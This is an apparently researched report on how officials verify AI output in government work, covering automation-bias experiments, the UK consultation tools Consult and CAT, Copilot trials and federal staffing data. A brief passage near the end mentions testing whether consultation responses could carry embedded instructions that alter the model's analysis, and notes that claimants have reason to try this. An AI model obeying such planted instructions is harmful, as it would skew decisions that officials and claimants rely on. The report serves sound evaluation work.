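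Peter may not find even half the errors. The radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions after seeing only ten correct ones, and Peter would see about a hundred correct decisions for every error. Neither experiment tested an error rate as low as 1%, so they can't show how far his attention would fall. Better agents would still leave fewer wrong decisions overall, but an agency shouldn't expect a checker who caught 74% of frequent errors to catch the same share of rare ones.

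### Remedies

The most popular remedy, having the AI explain its answers, has a poor record. In the police experiment, explanations had no significant effect on trust, whether or not the advice matched the officers' instincts. In the wildlife experiment, people with AI explanations caught the fewest errors. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can increase reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, whereas links to sources are associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. A source makes the second step of the check easier, but an explanation may only make the answer feel complete. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025), which shares two authors with Selten's study, argues that explanations help only in some circumstances. For checking Anna's claim, the five payslips would be more useful to Peter than an explanation that £360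 is more than £350.

Confidence scores could direct a reviewer's attention to the claims that need checking. Blanchard and colleagues cite work in which matching a model's explanations to its actual confidence narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how accurate the model was. Highlighting the words a model is unsure of has also changed users' behaviour. These methods can help only if the system is less sure when it is wrong. An agent that correctly averages the five payslips it can read may be very confident about refusing Anna, even if the refusal is wrong. General warnings are easier to add but do less. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its advice about as often as those who didn't see it.

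Peter could also decide before he sees the agent's answer. This would protect him from anchoring, the pull of an answer seen first. It would also make him look at the file, so it could help with both noticing and evidence. But in the Joint Research Centre's study, participants wrote down what they valued in an applicant before they saw any advice, and the AI still shifted their choices. They hadn't judged the individual applicants first, so this was only a partial test. The police results suggest the opposite danger, that an official who has already made up his mind will dismiss good advice that contradicts him. Deciding first also takes about as long as doing the work unaided, so an agency could reasonably require it for a sample or for high-stakes claims but would save little time if it required it for every claim.

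Yin and colleagues argued for planting errors on grounds of incentives, and the case is stronger when real errors are rare. Suppose the office adds 20 false decisions to Peter's 1,000, and he finds ten of them along with five real errors. He caught half of the planted errors, so the office can estimate that he also caught half of the real ones and that about five remain. This estimate is rough, because a checker who catches half on average could easily find anywhere from six to 14 of the 20, but without planted errors the office would have no estimate. Errors would also make up about 3% of what Peter sees instead of 1%, so a larger share of his objections would be right.

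Irons and colleagues show how an office might create errors to plant. They asked a language model for plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail. They used these answers only to measure how well people checked, so their experiment doesn't show that planting errors keeps people alert. Planted errors also measure only whether people catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

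A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because both reviewers tend to find the same errors. If two people each find half of the errors independently, together they find 75%. But suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each still finds half overall, but together they find only 59%. They may do worse still if each relies on the other to be careful. The second reviewer should therefore have different information or training from the first. For example, one might know local employers and the other the case law.

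The wildlife experiment shows that using an AI system as the second reviewer carries its own risk. The researchers had told that system to justify the answer, and a system told to look for faults might do better. Irons and colleagues cite evidence that explanations that give the case both for and against a claim can reduce overreliance, though they may not remove it.

More time helps if people use it to look at evidence. Kelley and colleagues cite research in which office workers said lack of time made it harder to think critically about AI output, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as checking gets harder. But in the wildlife experiment, people with the three paragraphs caught about twice as many errors as those with AI explanations, and spent only eight seconds longer per answer, or a little over two hours per 1,000 answers. Giving Peter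 the relevant documents may help more than extending his deadline.

Training works better when it is specific. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of three kinds of task in which people got better at detecting an AI system's errors after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. Peter would probably gain more from a note that the agent mishandles one-off overtime than from a day's course on how language models work. Somebody would first have to discover that problem by auditing the agent's decisions or reading the appeals.

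## Evaluated tools: AI that sorts public consultations, checked by officials

Most of those experiments used invented or historical material. British officials have also measured human checking on live government work, using two AI tools that sort responses to public consultations. In a consultation, a government asks anyone interested to comment on a proposal. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) puts the number in the UK at about 600 a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Without AI, analysts read some of the responses to list the themes, then read the rest and mark which themes each one mentions.

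The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the UK government, built a tool called Consult to do much of this. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, built another, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). Both divide the work into the same four steps.

| Step | Consult | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposes themes | Draws themes from all the responses and gives examples of each | Reads the responses several times in shuffled batches, merges the results and lists rare points separately |
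| Officials revise the themes | Policy staff edit, merge, split or add themes | Staff read a random sample of responses, then edit, drop or add themes |
| AI assigns responses to themes | A language model labels each response | Several models vote on each label |
| Officials check and interpret | Reviewers in the trials corrected the labels, and policy staff draw conclusions | Checking labels is optional, and staff choose quotations and write the report |

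Officials direct the AI at the second step, by deciding which themes go on the list, and check its work at the fourth. A missing theme usually does more damage than a wrong label, because the AI can't assign any response to a theme that isn't on the list.

### An F1 score worked by hand

Both teams used the F1 score to measure how closely the AI's labels matched people's. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the AI misses a label or adds a wrong one. Suppose a woman writes that the man who injected her lips had no training or insurance, and that nobody asked her age. The AI labels her response "training" and "hygiene". If a reviewer removes "hygiene" and adds "insurance" and "age limits", the AI has added one wrong label and missed two.

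The reviewer kept one of the AI's two labels, so its precision is 1/2. The AI had found one of the reviewer's three final labels, so its recall is 1/3. The F1 score combines them:

2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4.

The evaluators calculated a score like this for each response and averaged the scores. This method treats the reviewer's labels as correct, although another reviewer might have chosen different ones.

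### Scotland: what the reviewers changed

Consult's first live trial was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four policy staff worked on the themes. Six reviewers then divided more than 2,000 responses among themselves and corrected the AI's labels. The average F1 score was 0.76. Reviewers left the labels unchanged on 60% of responses, and the median check took 23 seconds.

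If 60% of responses scored 1 and the average was 0.76, the other 40% must have averaged about 0.4, like the woman's response above. This figure is approximate because Makinson and colleagues left responses with no themes out of the score. When reviewers disagreed with Consult, they usually disagreed with a large part of its answer. But a low score can reflect a small change, because many responses have only one or two themes, and replacing a response's only label gives a score of 0.

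The changes were concentrated on a few themes. On the question with the fewest themes, one theme accounted for more than half of all the labels that reviewers removed. It fell from 318 responses to 250, while another rose from 277 to 329. The two most common themes therefore swapped places, and an official relying on the AI's counts would have named the wrong one as the most common. Makinson and colleagues call the overall effect on rankings negligible, and most themes moved by less than one place or so.

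Consult was also poor at detecting relevant points that were missing from the list of themes, an ability that exception handling relies on. Both the AI and the reviewers could label such points "Other". Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they were removing Consult's label "No reason given". Some of the 793 were the reviewers' own mistakes, and some only marked negative comments. Reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had appeared on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it. Consult still did not flag them as missing when it labelled the responses.

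### The welfare trial and its human baseline

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a much larger trial, on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits and employment support. 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions, and the median check took 19 seconds. This time only the reviewers, not the AI, could use a label for points missing from the list, and they used it for 4.5% of answers.

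The trial had two phases. In the first, two reviewers separately corrected the labels on each of 17,000 answers, which showed how much people differ in labelling the same answer. In the second, a single reviewer corrected the labels on each of 70,738 answers.

| | Two reviewers compared | Consult and one reviewer compared |
|---|---|---|
| Identical labels | 65% | 73% |
| Average F1 score | 0.710 | 0.816 |

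The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because its labels were closer to reviewers' labels than reviewers' labels were to each other's. The study's design makes that result likely even if the AI is mediocre. Reviewers edited labels that Consult had already assigned, and two people who edit the same draft usually end up further from each other than either is from the draft. Suppose two reviewers with no skill each change the labels on a random 27% of answers. Each agrees with the AI 73% of the time, but both leave an answer unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), so they agree with each other on little more than half of the answers. The real reviewers agreed with each other 65% of the time, which suggests that they tended to object to the same answers.

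The two columns also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes in between. On a separate set of answers from a campaign website, Consult's scores rose sharply between phases, from 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers to about 0.86. Better themes, different answers or more practised reviewers could all have contributed. For these campaign answers, the Incubator also gives the reviewers' first-phase score against each other. It was 0.48, slightly higher than Consult's scores in that phase, so the AI did not beat the human baseline when both comparisons came from the same phase.

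That baseline also varies between tests. Makinson and colleagues mention an earlier test in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. Consult's 0.76 in Scotland is below that score but above the human baseline of 0.71 in the welfare trial.

Reviewers could see the AI's labels, so anchoring may have inflated their agreement with Consult and with each other. Neither trial deliberately included wrong labels, so the trials can't be used to estimate what share of Consult's errors the reviewers caught. If a reviewer accepted a wrong label, even after only two seconds, these figures count the label as correct.

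### CAT with and without the AI's labels in view

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a blind evaluation, in which people produced their own themes and labels without seeing the AI's. It also reports live pilots, in which officials started from CAT's output and changed whatever they disagreed with.

| | Blind | Live pilots, AI's work visible |
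|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that CAT found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for assigning responses to themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The difference between 0.75 and 0.93 is not a reliable measure of the anchoring effect, because too much else changed. Most of the blind responses came from people recruited online to answer test questions, and crowd-workers labelled them. The live responses came from a consultation on booking driving tests and a survey of residents of Kharkiv, in Ukraine, and social researchers checked a sample of 720. In the blind evaluation the AI applied themes that people had written, while in the pilots it applied themes it had largely written itself. The department also upgraded the models for some of the pilots.

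The figures for finding themes also have problems. In the blind evaluation, a language model judged, imperfectly, whether two themes matched. The live count was strict in that it treated a theme as wrong if an official substantially changed its title, even if the description stayed the same. Both evaluations included a consultation on a national transport strategy. CAT found about 75% of the themes on three of that consultation's questions in the blind evaluation and 84% across 19 questions in the live one. That gap is smaller than the overall gap of 15 points, but the two figures cover different sets of questions.

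In the blind evaluation, about 29% of the labels CAT assigned to an average response were ones that people had not chosen. In the pilots, reviewers rejected only about 4%. Anchoring probably explains some of the difference, since reviewers who see a plausible label may leave it alone, but clearer themes and better models would also lower the rejection rate. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning reviewers to two groups, giving both the same responses, and showing the AI's labels to only one group.

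The blind results are good evidence that CAT can match crowd-workers. The Department for Transport measured agreement using kappa, which corrects for chance. On all eight questions given to the crowd-workers, CAT agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another.

There is much less evidence about trained researchers. On one transport question, which two researchers labelled without seeing CAT's answers, kappa was 0.77 between the researchers but only 0.60 between CAT and the human labels. On the Kharkiv question, where researchers corrected CAT's labels, kappa was lower between people (0.75) than between CAT and people (0.92). Each comparison used 50 responses, so chance could explain part of these differences. Even so, an agency should want a blind comparison before it relies on the AI's labels.

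### Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses

The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, for a review of the water industry in England and Wales, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts "only needed 22 hours to check the results".

Twenty-two hours works out to about 1.6 seconds per response, which is too little for anyone to read a response and judge its themes. At the 19 to 23 seconds per response typical of the other trials, one person could check roughly 3,400 to 4,200 responses in 22 hours, and fewer if many were long.

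The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, says the evaluation compared Consult's output with that of expert human reviewers on a sample of responses. The experts were therefore testing the tool, and most responses kept the labels the AI gave them.

Four campaigns supplied 48,345 of the 50,114 responses, or 96%. Two of them ran surveys based on the official questions, and the Commission added their answers to the main analysis where the wording matched. It dealt with the other two campaigns separately. One of these had supplied 970 responses based on a single template. Many of the official questions were multiple choice and needed no thematic analysis.

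Policy experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. This was a sensible use of their time, because a regulator's 40-page submission may contain evidence that no theme can capture. It also meant that a person was more likely to read a response from an organisation than one from a member of the public.

The press release says that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups on 83% of responses, while the groups agreed with each other on only 55%. This comparison favours the AI, which had two chances to match. A more useful measure is how often the groups agreed with each other on a different answer from Consult's. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* reports that reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 64% to 69% of responses. If one group left 64% unchanged and the other 69%, both did so on about 50% (64 + 69 − 83). Since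 the groups agreed with each other on 55%, they agreed on a different answer from Consult's on only about 5%. That is encouraging, but both groups had seen Consult's suggestions, so they may have accepted some of the same errors.

### Where the officials' effort went

Consult saves less time than the two-hour figure suggests when officials check every label. The Incubator for AI estimates that central government receives 23 million answers to consultation questions a year and would need 75,000 working days to analyse them by hand. At seven and a half hours a day, that is nearly 90 seconds per answer. A typical check of Consult's labels took about a quarter as long, not counting the work on themes. Scottish reviewers no longer wanted to check everything, but they were uneasy about trusting the AI without any checks.

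The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response. They would still review the themes and could search the sorted responses on a dashboard. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments since its pilot began. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

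The Department for Transport had already made checking CAT's labels optional. People choose whether to answer consultations, so their views may not represent the public's. In its guidance, the department therefore prefers phrases like "a dominant view" to exact percentages, and a few wrong labels rarely change such a phrase. The department decided that its staff would do more good by revising themes and interpreting the results than by checking labels.

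Revising themes was demanding. CAT's users reported spending an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses they read, or 96 seconds each, about four or five times as long as a typical check of Consult's labels. They often wanted to discuss a change with a colleague, and some struggled to decide whether accessible travel should be one theme or several. The Scottish staff went through several rounds of revision and found each as hard as the last, partly because they feared they couldn't correct a theme after signing it off. By the end, they thought they should have changed the AI's themes less.

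Officials also had knowledge about the decision that the AI lacked. For example, they split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic because they needed information on each. Directing the AI's work in this way gives officials real power over the result. CAT's reviewers may remove a theme they think is unimportant for policy, and an awkward objection removed at this step will not appear in later counts. Reviewers have to give reasons for their changes, so an auditor could at least look for such removals.

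Even when they use AI, officials sometimes still read every response. A call for evidence on digital inclusion drew 800 responses, and DSIT's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* states that officials reviewed every one by hand as well as with AI. The Incubator found that officials needed to read them all to write the report.

### How many responses to read

CAT's staff must decide how many responses to read before they can trust the list of themes. The department gives them a loosely Bayesian rule, in which they start with an estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. They use a calculator, based on 200,000 simulated consultations, to get a suggested number that should give about 95% confidence that no main theme is missing. If they are still finding new themes after reading that many responses, they keep reading until no new ones appear.

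In the department's example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses. The calculator gives a recommended sample of 120 responses. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If a theme appears in 5% of responses, the chance that none of 120 random responses mentions it is 0.95 to the power of 120, or about 0.2%. With 15 such themes, the chance of missing at least one is about 3%.

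In the simpler calculation, the number of responses to read hardly depends on the size of the consultation. Reading 120 would work nearly as well for a consultation with 200,000 responses as for one with 5,000, so the savings grow with size. At 96 seconds each, reading 120 responses takes a little over three hours.

The rule works much better for common themes than for rare ones. A point made by 50 of 5,000 respondents (1%) has about a 30% chance of not appearing in the sample. CAT lists rare points separately for this reason, and officials review that list, but they can't tell from a small sample what is missing from it. The rule also relies on readers recognising a new theme after they have seen the AI's list.

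The department justifies making checks optional partly by pointing out that users get a confidence interval for each theme. To calculate it, CAT draws 1,000 random resamples from the labelled responses and records how much each theme's share varies. The interval doesn't account for the AI's labelling mistakes. Suppose 15% of 25,600 responses mention cost, but the AI assigns that theme to 20%. The interval will run from about 19.5% to 20.5% and exclude the true figure, because the resamples reuse the AI's wrong labels.

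The department also could not use the model's confidence to choose which labels to check. Its staff found that the model appeared to assign a very high probability to every label they tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong. They suggest looking instead for responses that the models label differently. This might work better, but it would still miss errors that the models share.

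### What carries over to decisions about a person

These trials are direct evidence that officials can move from sorting documents to directing an AI system and interpreting its output, but much weaker evidence that an agency could divide casework the same way.

Errors do less harm in consultations than in casework. If Consult assigns a theme to 280 responses instead of 300, the minister will probably read the same conclusion, but if an AI agent wrongly refuses 20 claims, 20 people lose money. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, the harm from one wrong label is close to zero. It can therefore make sense to stop checking even when reviewers would change the labels on 27% of answers, a rate no benefits office could accept for an agent's decisions on claims.

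The checks were also unusually easy. A reviewer had the whole answer, often 30 or 40 words, on the screen next to the list of themes. Peter can't find out in 19 seconds why Anna earned £540 in one week, because the explanation isn't in the file. He also has to apply a legal rule, and his mistakes can end up before a tribunal.

Accuracy is easier to measure in casework than in consultations. The Department for Transport found that "ground truth is slippery" in consultations, since experts can reasonably disagree about what a response means. Many benefit claims, however, have a correct answer in law, which appeals and careful audits can reveal. A benefits agency could therefore measure whether its checkers were right, not just whether they agreed with the AI.

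It would also have to find out whose cases went wrong. The welfare trial found almost the same F1 score for answers from people with a disability (0.819) and without one (0.815). However, if reviewers accepted the AI's misreadings of disabled people's answers, those errors would not have lowered the score. CAT's test for bias is stronger because it used blind labels, and it found no consistent disadvantage for any group. But it included only 11 people aged 70 or over and seven without formal qualifications, and many benefit claimants belong to those groups.

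The Department for Transport is still testing whether someone could write a consultation response containing instructions that change the model's analysis. Claimants have more reason to try this than most consultation respondents, because their rent can depend on the outcome.

Public support for these tools may not extend to casework either. Nesta, a British innovation charity, discussed Consult with 144 members of the public. Most were comfortable with it because it handles a small part of the process, has human oversight and doesn't make decisions. An agent that refuses a claim does make a decision, even if Peter approves the refusal.

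The sampling rule is the part of CAT that would transfer worst. Reading 120 responses works because a single mention of a common theme puts it on the list for everybody. If an agent decides 1% of claims wrongly, a random sample of 120 has the same 30% chance of containing none of the errors. Even if Peter finds one, he can correct only that claim unless he can work out what went wrong and search for the others.

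## Trials, surveys and staffing records: is the work changing?

Consult and CAT each do one job for a small number of teams. Far more officials use AI as a general office assistant that drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches files on request. In late 2024 the British government gave one such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to 20,000 staff. If AI were already turning officials into people who direct and verify its work, trials of this size might show it, and so might government staffing records.

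### Twenty-six minutes a day

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a three-month trial in 12 government organisations. In a survey towards the end, 7,115 users estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from ranges that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, and counted the top range as 60 minutes, to get an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Users reported the largest savings on drafting documents. About 17% noticed no clear saving.

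Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group. The people who answered the survey were also probably keener on Copilot than the rest. About a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, but only 2% of respondents said they didn't use it at all. If everyone who didn't respond saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. If respondents estimated their own savings accurately, the true average could be anywhere between nine and 26 minutes.

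Over 70% of users in the trial agreed that Copilot cut the time they spent on searching and mundane tasks and gave them more time for strategic work. The trial could not establish what they did with that time, so this is at most limited support for the idea that AI frees officials for higher judgement.

### From saved minutes to finished work

Suppose Peter says that Copilot saved him 20 minutes on a letter to Anna's employer. He spent 20 minutes on it and guesses that it would otherwise have taken 40. But without Copilot he might not have written the letter at all, in which case using it added 20 minutes to his work. And if the employer takes three weeks to reply, the office decides Anna's claim no sooner. To find out whether its output had risen, the office would have to count the claims it decided and check that it wasn't getting more of them wrong.

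The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) dealt with part of this problem. Of the department's 1,000 licence holders, 300 kept a diary for a week. They recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot, how long each task took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. If someone hadn't used the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as a loss.

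| Average hours saved per task | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The adjustment may be too harsh, because a task that someone would not otherwise have done can still be worth doing. But it shows how much of an apparent saving can come from work that nobody needed. Multiplying each adjusted average by the number of uses gives about two hours saved per person in the week, or 24 minutes a day. This is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, but both figures depend on users guessing how long they would have taken without Copilot, so the agreement is limited evidence that either is accurate.

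The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used it.

| | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
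| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results, and later versions of Copilot may do better. Still, two of the rows suggest problems that the diaries may not have recorded. The diarists thought Copilot saved them over half an hour on data analysis, but the people who used it for the timed Excel task were slower and less accurate than those without it. Copilot users finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner, but correcting the slides would take up most of the time saved.

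The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings were raising productivity, and six colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement in those who had them. This is weak evidence against a gain, because productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. The Colorado trial of AI-assisted questionnaires did time public employees on real files, and found a saving of only four seconds a draft.

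### A comparison group, and what staff did with the time

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) also surveyed people without Copilot. The department had given licences to 3,549 central-office staff, many of them volunteers. It asked 1,716 of these users and 2,535 non-users how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After allowing for differences in grade, age, type of job and interest in AI, it estimated that Copilot users saved 19 minutes a day.

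The department's 19 minutes is an average of its estimates for eight separate tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 26 minutes. The estimates range from nine minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching, and they add up to 155. If these were right, someone who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours. Only 30% of users said they saved more than one hour, so the estimates for individual tasks are probably too high. One of them is a daily saving of 19 minutes on scheduling meetings, a task on which the Department for Business and Trade's diarists lost time.

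The estimate also depends heavily on one adjustment. It was 10 minutes before any adjustment and 11 or 12 after allowing for grade, age and job, but 19 when the Department for Work and Pensions allowed for interest in AI. The department suggests that people who are keen on AI would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, perhaps because they like to refine their emails. That is possible, but 77% of users were extremely interested in keeping their licences, which gave them a reason to report short times, and no adjustment for interest in AI can correct for that.

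This survey is more useful on how people used the time they saved. Of the users who saved time, 89% said they had spent it on other work, and around 60% had used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. In interviews, people described moving on to projects, strategy and support for senior leaders, and several said they now did work they would not otherwise have had time for. They did not describe having less work. An agency could benefit a good deal from this without any change in headcount, but it would need to know whether the extra projects were worth doing.

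The officials also said in interviews that they routinely reviewed and edited Copilot's drafts, because they felt responsible for the final version, and that they trusted it most on material they already knew. A few found that checking took as long as doing the work themselves would have. One had to go back and check Copilot's search results for relevance, and concluded that doing the job by hand from the start would have been better. These officials were checking help with their own work and could discard a draft and write another, which is a more modest kind of verification than reviewing a queue of decisions made by an AI agent. The trial also left out the department's frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so it can't show how Copilot affects casework.

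According to Microsoft, nine of the 12 organisations in the cross-government trial kept their licences, and the British government later expanded to 31,000 licences. Staff liked the tool, and 82% in the trial said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it. That popularity is a fair reason to keep the tool, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many staff an agency needs.

### Who federal agencies employ

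If AI were changing the work itself, agencies might come to employ different kinds of people. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, looked for such a change in US government employment records from early 2019 to late 2024. They scored each occupation using a 2021 index that estimates how closely AI's abilities match the tasks in a job. They then measured each agency's exposure to AI as the average score of its staff.

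Pieroni and Rossello Roig found that when an agency's exposure rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, its share of routine posts (administrative, clerical and blue-collar) fell by 1.4 percentage points and its share of expert posts (professional and technical) rose by 1.5 points. They interpret this as reallocation from routine to expert work, without large-scale displacement.

But each occupation's score is fixed, so an agency's exposure can change only when its mix of occupations changes. Suppose an agency employs 40 mechanics, whose job scores −1, and 60 analysts, whose job scores +1. Its exposure is 0.2. If five mechanics retire and the agency hires five analysts, exposure rises to 0.3 and the routine share falls from 40% to 35%, even if nobody there has ever used AI. If the agency then replaced five analysts with mechanics, both numbers would return to their original values, and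 the correlation would be just as strong.

The correlation may therefore show little more than that expert posts tend to have higher scores than routine ones. Pieroni and Rossello Roig acknowledge that they measure exposure to AI, not its use, and they don't claim that AI caused the changes. They argue that any built-in correlation is limited because the job categories and the scores come from separate sources, and their result holds when they remove the part of exposure that tracks routine occupations. But the same hires and departures still determine both sides of the comparison.

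Individual agencies also moved in different directions. The Air Force, the Navy and Veterans Affairs shifted steadily towards more exposed occupations, while Agriculture and Interior showed no clear trend. The Social Security Administration, the agency on the list most like Peter's, moved away from exposed occupations before partly recovering. Some of the sharpest changes, such as a jump at the Army in 2020, probably came from reorganisations or reclassifying jobs. Agencies may also have hired contractors for routine work, or moved paper forms online, which reduces clerical work without any AI.

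The pay results have a similar explanation. Pieroni and Rossello Roig measure wage compression by dividing an agency's median salary by its mean salary, so a higher ratio means pay is more compressed. Suppose five people in an office earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $120,000. The median is $60,000 and the mean is $70,000, a ratio of 0.86. If the clerk on $40,000 retires and the office hires an analyst on $80,000, the median becomes $80,000 and the mean $78,000, and the ratio rises to 1.03. Pay looks more compressed although nobody's pay changed. In the federal data, the ratio rises by only about 0.01 for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. The records don't show how pay varies within a grade, so they can't be used to tell whether AI has made any particular skill more or less valuable.

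Pieroni and Rossello Roig explain their findings with a model that draws on Garicano's account of hierarchies. In their model, AI can replace routine staff but makes experts more productive. When civil service rules stop an agency from cutting its clerks, it has reason to hire more experts to work with the AI. This is a plausible account of how a protected workforce might change, but the model assumes that AI replaces routine work and supports expert work, so it can't be evidence that this happened.

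The data are also too early to show much about AI agents. About two thirds of the period had passed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the British trials of office assistants began only as the data ended. Agents that settle cases did not cause the changes in the federal workforce between 2019 and 2022. Even newer records of this kind wouldn't show whether a lawyer drafts decisions or approves an agent's drafts, because they list a person's occupation and grade but not her daily tasks.

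### Asking a model about 435 kinds of job

Resh, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity*, took the opposite approach and used a language model to estimate what generative AI could do to federal jobs, regardless of who holds them now. For each of 435 types of job, the model picked out nine important kinds of knowledge, skill and ability from official job descriptions. It then gave each one three scores from 1 to 5, for how far AI would support it, require people to exercise it differently, and replace it. For the current version of the study, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

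| Average score out of 5 | White-collar jobs | Trade, craft and labouring jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports the skill | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| People must exercise it differently | 3.13 | 2.77 |
| AI replaces it | 2.66 | 2.50 |

Resh and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean support for a skill, not that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. Their study can't show such a gain because its participants didn't do any work.

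Secretaries, miscellaneous clerks and voucher examiners, who check claims for payment, scored highest for replacement. The model predicted that AI would compare records and flag the odd ones, while people would handle exceptions, verify compliance and answer for the final decision. That is close to the predicted shift from doing to verifying, in one of the jobs most like Peter's. For economists, data analysis scored 4 out of 5 for replacement, but knowledge of economic principles scored only 2. If the model is right, AI will take over parts of many jobs rather than replace some jobs entirely and leave others unchanged.

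These are a model's opinions, however, and there are few ways to check them. An older OpenAI model ranked the jobs similarly, but it used the same collection of research, so both models could easily have made the same mistake. That collection included the work behind the index that Pieroni and Rossello Roig used. Both studies point from clerical work towards expert work, but because of this overlap they support each other less than they seem to. Resh and colleagues describe their method as a prototype that still needs proper validation, yet they conclude that proposals for wholesale job cuts rest on an "empirically unfounded" confusion between helping workers and replacing them. Their scores are too weak to settle that. An agency can't tell from a score of 2.66 out of 5 how many voucher examiners it will need, and if AI took over half of each examiner's tasks, the agency might employ half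 as many without eliminating the job.

### Extra work at the front line

Frontline staff are largely missing from this evidence. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes how AI is affecting the people who issue permits, run court offices and assess claims for state and local government. Shorey drew on local news, academic research, public documents and private meetings with officials and technology companies. Her report is good evidence of the kinds of change that occur, but not of how common they are.

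In many of her cases, AI does the easy part of a job and staff do the rest. A chatbot that answers simple questions shortens calls and lets staff concentrate on specialised cases. But the callers who reach a person have already failed to get an answer from the chatbot, so staff spend more of their day on hard problems and angry people. Translation tools add work because human translators have to correct their mistakes, and a clerk who doesn't speak the language can't tell whether there are any.

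Shorey also cites a test that Amazon ran for the Australian government, in which people summarised regulatory documents better than AI on every measure. The researchers expected AI summaries to create work, because staff would have to return to the originals to check facts and find what was missing. In the timed summaries at the Department for Business and Trade, however, AI saved time. Neither test is large or recent enough to show whether today's models reduce work, and the answer probably depends on whether the reader already knows the material.

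She cites research by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, in which more than 75% of the workers surveyed said that AI had added to their workload in at least one way. The figure describes workers in general, and it doesn't measure how much work AI took away. Someone who spends five minutes a day correcting a tool that saves an hour could truthfully report an added workload.

Shorey describes one change that doesn't fit any of the roles in which officials direct or verify AI. Online systems often save staff time by getting claimants to enter their own data and scan their own documents, as Dutch student applicants began to do in the 1990s. She argues that officials then become supervisors of the public, who do, without pay or training, the work that employees used to do. Peter might spend his mornings correcting forms that people like Anna have filled in wrongly. An agency could report a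 large saving in staff time when much of the work had moved to claimants.

Shorey also describes officials moving into reviewing AI recommendations. Nevada has been developing a tool to work through a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. It would transcribe each hearing, summarise the evidence and recommend a decision, which an official would approve or override. She worries that officials who no longer talk to claimants will lack the context to judge these recommendations. Bainbridge similarly expected later plant operators to lack the skills of those who had run the process by hand.

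### Staffing decisions that run ahead of the evidence

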